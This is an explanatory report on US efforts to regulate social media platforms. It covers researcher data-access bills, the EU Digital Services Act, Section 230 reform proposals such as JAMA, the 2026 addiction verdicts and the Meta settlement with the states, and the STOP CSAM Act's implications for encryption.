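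The case for that protection comes mainly from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which wrote the model language that the sponsors used in 2022, according to the institute's *Knight Institute Welcomes Formal Introduction of Platform Transparency and Accountability Act*. Its policy director, Nadine Farid Johnson, says researchers work "under the threat of serious legal liability." Platforms have already taken action against researchers. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting ads through volunteers' browsers. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over research that used automated collection, and a judge dismissed the case the next year.

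Companies could also challenge the public reports as compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The judges reasoned that the law forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects. PATA's moderation statistics are less vulnerable to this argument because they use each platform's own rules as categories, as is the ad library, which would contain mostly facts. A description of why an algorithm ranks one post above another could be more vulnerable. It might also reveal trade secrets, although under the 2023 text the FTC may not require companies to disclose them.

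### What researchers lost and gained after 2021

While PATA was pending in Congress, companies withdrew data access they had offered voluntarily. Twitter had let approved academics download up to 10 million posts a month for free. In February 2023, under Elon Musk, it announced the end of free access, and its packages for large-scale use soon started at about $42,000 a month.

In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, excluded for-profit news organizations. Senator Coons complained about this when he and Cassidy urged the Senate to take up PATA. The bill's public database of popular posts would restore much of what CrowdTangle offered, and Meta could not close it. CrowdTangle's founder, Brandon Silverman, has endorsed PATA. He and Persily served in the expert group behind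 the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025), a report on access to public platform data.

The European Union already has a law of this kind. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets researchers ask platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for public data, or apply to a national regulator for data that only the company holds. The detailed rules for applying through a regulator took effect on October 29, 2025. A US university can apply, but its project must concern risks in the EU, so the team studying Instagram could get data on what girls see in France before it could get the same data for Ohio.

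Enforcement of the public-data rules has been slow. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome, leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data. It said this hampered research into whether minors encounter harmful content. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data, more than two years after the duty took effect for the company. The internal records the Instagram team would need are more sensitive than public posts, and companies have more reason to contest requests for them.

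## Could platforms be made liable for what their algorithms recommend?

Congress could make platforms liable for their recommendations by narrowing Section 230, but it has not done so. House Democrats introduced the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act to do this in October 2021, but it never reached a markup. Lawsuits have been more successful. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman through negligence, and Meta agreed to pay roughly $17 billion to settle claims by most of the states.

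### What JAMA would have changed

JAMA would have limited Section 230's central protection, for publishing other people's content, but not the clause on removing material in good faith. Under the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021* (2021), a platform would lose the central protection for a post, account or group if all of these were true:

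- The platform made a personalized recommendation, meaning that its software used "information specific to an individual" to make the item materially more prominent than others.
- It knew or should have known that it was making a personalized recommendation, or it made one recklessly.
- The recommendation materially contributed to a physical or severe emotional injury to any person.

The bill's long title and operative clause both use the "knew or should have known" standard. The Washington Times (2021), working from a draft, described the bill as covering platforms that "knowingly or recklessly" made a recommendation, which sounds harder to prove. The difference hardly matters, because the platform only has to know that it was recommending something, not that the material was dangerous. Law professor Eric Goldman pointed out in *There Is No Bottom When It Comes to Section 230 Reform Proposals*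 that any service making personalized recommendations knows that it does so. Despite the word "malicious" in the bill's name, a company acting in good faith would meet the knowledge requirement every time it ran its ranking software.

The injury requirement is therefore the main limit on the bill. But the injured person does not have to be the user who saw the recommendation, so someone defamed in a recommended video could also qualify.

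JAMA exempts services that had five million or fewer monthly visitors, counting their subsidiaries and affiliates, in any three of the previous twelve months. A service that was larger for the other nine could still be exempt. The bill also exempts results that respond directly to a user's search, and companies that provide infrastructure such as web hosting, domain registration or data storage to other services. It would have applied to recommendations made more than 180 days after enactment.

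### The test account under three kinds of feed

Blumenthal's staff created an Instagram account for an imaginary 13-year-old girl. After it followed a few accounts promoting eating disorders, Instagram suggested more of them. A real girl with the same account might have become ill. Under JAMA, Section 230 would no longer protect Instagram if she could show that the suggestions materially contributed to her illness, because the bill's definition of an algorithm expressly covers recommending accounts and Instagram used information about her to choose them. Proving that contribution would be difficult, because she was already looking at such material before the recommendations began.

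A chronological feed of the accounts a user follows is a harder case. The list of accounts is specific to that user, and Goldman concluded that even a feed showing only friends' posts would lose protection. Instagram could argue that sorting by date does not make one followed account more prominent than another. The outcome would depend on whether a court compared each post with the rest of the user's feed or with everything on Instagram, which the bill does not specify. Instagram would keep its protection if it showed every user the same posts in date order.

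If a user searched Instagram for "extreme dieting", the results would fall under the search exemption. Accounts that Instagram suggested the next day because of that search probably would not, since they would not be a direct response to it.

Even if Instagram lost its protection, the girl would need a valid legal claim. She would probably sue for negligence under state law and have to prove that Instagram owed her reasonable care, failed to provide it and so caused her illness. Instagram could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choice of what to recommend. JAMA would let a court consider these questions, but it would not make the girl more likely to win on them.

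This limits what the bill could have done about the problems its sponsors described. Frank Pallone said that designing algorithms to promote "extremism, disinformation, and harmful content is a conscious choice." But a false story about a vaccine or an election usually gives nobody a right to sue, however widely a platform recommends it. A defamatory story does give the person defamed that right. Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used defamation as his main example in written testimony for the House hearing of December 1, 2021 (Volokh, 2021). If YouTube recommended a defamatory video because of a viewer's interests, the person defamed could sue YouTube under the bill, since defamation often causes severe emotional injury. JAMA might therefore have helped people who had been defamed more readily than teenagers with eating disorders.

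### Objections to JAMA

Goldman argued that platforms cannot predict which user posts will contribute to a severe injury, so they would restrict all of them. That prediction is probably too strong, because most posts could not support a lawsuit with or without Section 230. Goldman's argument about legal costs is more persuasive. Judges can now dismiss many cases before the company has to hand over documents or question witnesses. Under JAMA, a plaintiff could get past that stage by adding a claim of severe emotional injury to almost any complaint. Even a company that expected to win might remove a post because that was cheaper than defending it.

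Trade associations made similar objections in more general terms. Carl Szabo said in NetChoice's *The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Acts of 2021 Act Does Not Achieve* that the bill threatened the balance between free expression and safety. The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) called the bill's standards "impossible to implement" and said it undercut First Amendment values.

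Volokh was more concerned about what platforms would recommend instead. They would stay immune if they recommended whatever was most popular overall. They would also run little risk in recommending established news organizations, which are less likely to defame people and can agree to cover a platform's legal costs. A hip-hop fan would see the most popular music in any genre, and amateur creators would lose viewers to professional ones.

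The incentive to recommend popular material could also keep engagement-based ranking in use under JAMA, although Haugen expected a change to Section 230 to end it. A platform could still rank posts by total clicks and comments if it showed every user the same list, and provocative posts would still rise to the top. The girl in the test would be less likely to see a stream of posts about dieting, but a country at risk of violence might see little improvement.

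Goldman listed other ways around the bill. A site could turn its recommendations into searches by asking visitors to click for articles "meant for you." It could also demote some posts instead of promoting others, because JAMA covers only increases in prominence. The definition would also cover some harmless practices, such as using a person's location to choose local content.

JAMA's sponsors had no chance to fix these problems in committee. The bill went to the House Subcommittee on Communications and Technology on October 18, 2021, and advanced no further, according to LegiScan's *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021* (2021).

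### Other ways to regulate ranking

Two other bills considered at the same hearing would also have removed protection because of how a platform used algorithms. The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act was narrower than JAMA. It covered only claims over international terrorism and conspiracies to interfere with civil rights, so it would not have applied to the girl's illness. It exempted services with 10 million or fewer monthly visitors. It also exempted sorting by date, user rating or number of views, so a chronological feed would have kept its protection.

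Volokh expected the terrorism provision to make platforms cautious about lawful speech. A platform often cannot tell whether Hamas or an independent supporter produced a video. Only the Hamas video would expose it to liability, but the safest course would be to recommend neither.

The Preserving Constitutionally Protected Speech Act would have removed large platforms' protection from liability when they used an algorithm to promote content, unless the user "knowingly and willfully" chose that algorithm. Volokh noted that a platform might comply by asking each user to click a button accepting its usual recommendations. If a click was not enough, the bill gave little indication of what would be.

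The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, which the Senate version of KOSA incorporates, would let users choose a feed that does not use their personal data, but it would give those who kept the ordinary feed no new right to sue. Either the alternative feed or the opt-out in the House KIDS Act could stop the suggestions to the girl in the test without a lawsuit, but only if she used the option or the platform made it the default.

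The Social Media NUDGE Act of 2022 would have had researchers study ways to add friction and the FTC write rules based on that research. This was closer to Haugen's idea of making people open a link before sharing it. Such measures slow down every post, so a platform does not have to decide which ones are harmful. They would do less for the girl in the test, whose recommendations came directly from Instagram, not from other users' shares.

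### How lawsuits got past Section 230

While these bills stalled, plaintiffs looked for claims that did not depend on what users had posted. Thousands of them, including individuals, school districts and states, sued Meta and other companies, arguing that the companies had designed their services to be addictive and had failed to protect minors. Federal judges combined many of the cases before Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a district judge in Oakland, California.

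Judge Gonzalez Rogers examined the claims feature by feature. She ruled that Section 230 barred a claim to the extent that it attacked Meta's role as a publisher of other people's content, but that other claims could continue. She found that many design features involved publishing, and called the statute "a fairly significant limitation" on the claims by states and school districts.

Meta appealed at once, but the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal on August 10, 2026, in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). A company can normally appeal only after the trial court has finished with the case. Courts make an exception for a right not to stand trial at all, because a later appeal could not restore it. Meta argued that Section 230 grants such a right, citing the words "No cause of action may be brought." The judges read those words as displacing conflicting state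 laws. They held that Section 230 gives companies a defense against liability but does not exempt them from trial.

The ruling left open which design claims Section 230 bars, but it affects the timing and cost of litigation. In an EFF article, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) argued that small services would take down users' posts to avoid expensive lawsuits. Trial judges can still dismiss a weak case at the start, so the danger arises mainly when a judge wrongly refuses to do so. The company must then settle or pay for a trial before an appeals court can correct the mistake, unless the trial judge permits an early appeal. Gonzalez Rogers had refused Meta that permission in the individual injury cases.

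Mike Masnick, a longtime defender of Section 230, wrote in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (Techdirt, 2026) that courts had steadily weakened the law over three or four years while Congress talked about reforming it. The Oakland cases partly support that view. Courts allowed claims about design, but Section 230 still blocked a substantial part of what the plaintiffs wanted to argue.

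### The 2026 verdicts and the Meta settlement

The first of these trials to produce a verdict against Meta and YouTube was in a California state court. A 20-year-old woman, identified by the court as Kaley or KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that Meta and YouTube repeatedly questioned whether the evidence extended to content that Section 230 protects. The jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

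The table covers that case and two brought by states. The figures for the state cases come from ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

| Case | Main allegations | Result | Money | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaley against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Negligent design harmed her mental health | Verdict against both companies, March 2026 | $3 million, plus a recommended $3 million in punitive damages | Judge refused a new trial in June; both companies appealed in July |
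| New Mexico against Meta | Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and hid what it knew about sexual exploitation | Verdict for the state, March 2026 | $375 million penalty, plus $567 million to address harms | In August the judge also ordered warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month for minors |
| States against Meta, Oakland and elsewhere | Meta designed addictive features and hid the dangers | Settlement, August 26, 2026 | Up to $18 billion | Florida and New Mexico stayed out |

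News organizations disagreed about the size of the settlement. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reported $17 billion and 47 states, but the roundup she and a colleague published later that day reported up to $18 billion and 48 states. Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, reported up to $17.1 billion. All three amounts are less than a tenth of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

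The settlement came in the second week of the Oakland trial, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. The states began investigating after newspaper reports that started with the Wall Street Journal's 2021 articles on Haugen's documents. Meta agreed to cap the time children spend on Instagram and Facebook each day, stop push notifications during school hours and limit features such as like counts. It also promised stronger age checks and controls on harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm. Florida's attorney general refused to join because the terms were not tough enough.

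Some of these terms resemble what KOSA would require, and the promise about eating disorders goes beyond the main obligation in the House bill. But the settlement binds only Meta. Attorneys general who signed it urged other platforms to adopt similar measures.

The Los Angeles verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, but a jury's decision does not bind other courts. An appeal could also test how far Section 230 protects the features at issue. Features like autoplay are easier to challenge, because a plaintiff can argue that autoplay keeps children watching regardless of what the videos contain. The girl in the test would have a weaker case, because she would be complaining that Instagram led her to accounts promoting anorexia, and the harm would come from other users' posts. JAMA was written for claims like hers, and the success of the design lawsuits does not show that such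 claims would succeed without a law of that kind.

### The Hawley–Durbin bill

In late 2026, Congress was considering a narrower exception to Section 230 for child sexual exploitation. It was in the STOP CSAM Act (S. 1829), a bill on child sexual abuse material from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin. Coons had hoped to attach his safe harbor for researchers to this bill. Hawley announced in July that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill would include the STOP CSAM Act.

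Victims could sue an online service or app store that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted sexual exploitation, assisted it or hosted abuse material, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026), a digest by the news site anoni.net. Recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. The site's Chinese edition, *美國國防授權法案協商中的 STOP CSAM Act 與端對端加密* (2026), adds that victims could choose between their actual losses and a fixed $300,000, that they would have no deadline for suing, and that companies could not use Section 230 to limit the claims.

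This approach avoids two of JAMA's weaknesses. The required state of mind concerns the abuse itself, so a company would not be liable merely for running a recommendation system. The bill also gives victims a legal claim instead of only removing a defense for companies. But it would not help the girl in the test, because posts about extreme dieting are not sexual exploitation.

The main objection concerns end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) argued in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote* that the bill threatens everyone who uses such messaging. EFF fears that a court could call a company reckless for hosting material it cannot see, which would push companies to weaken encryption to scan messages. The June text partly addresses this by barring courts from holding a company liable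 solely because it used encryption, though they could consider the encryption as evidence. A company could also defend itself by proving that it could not remove the material without compromising encryption. EFF replies that this defense comes too late for a small service, which would already be paying for a lawsuit.

More than 100 groups opposing child exploitation and trafficking asked congressional leaders in October to keep the measure in the defense bill. In November, Hawley and Durbin introduced a separate bill to stop companies from forcing cases about online harm to minors into private arbitration. Mollenkamp reported that Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told a Senate hearing that the right to sue could be "a right in name only" without such a change.

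The House version of the defense bill did not contain the STOP CSAM Act. As of December 5, 2026, House and Senate negotiators had not published their final text, and Mullin expected a vote the following week.
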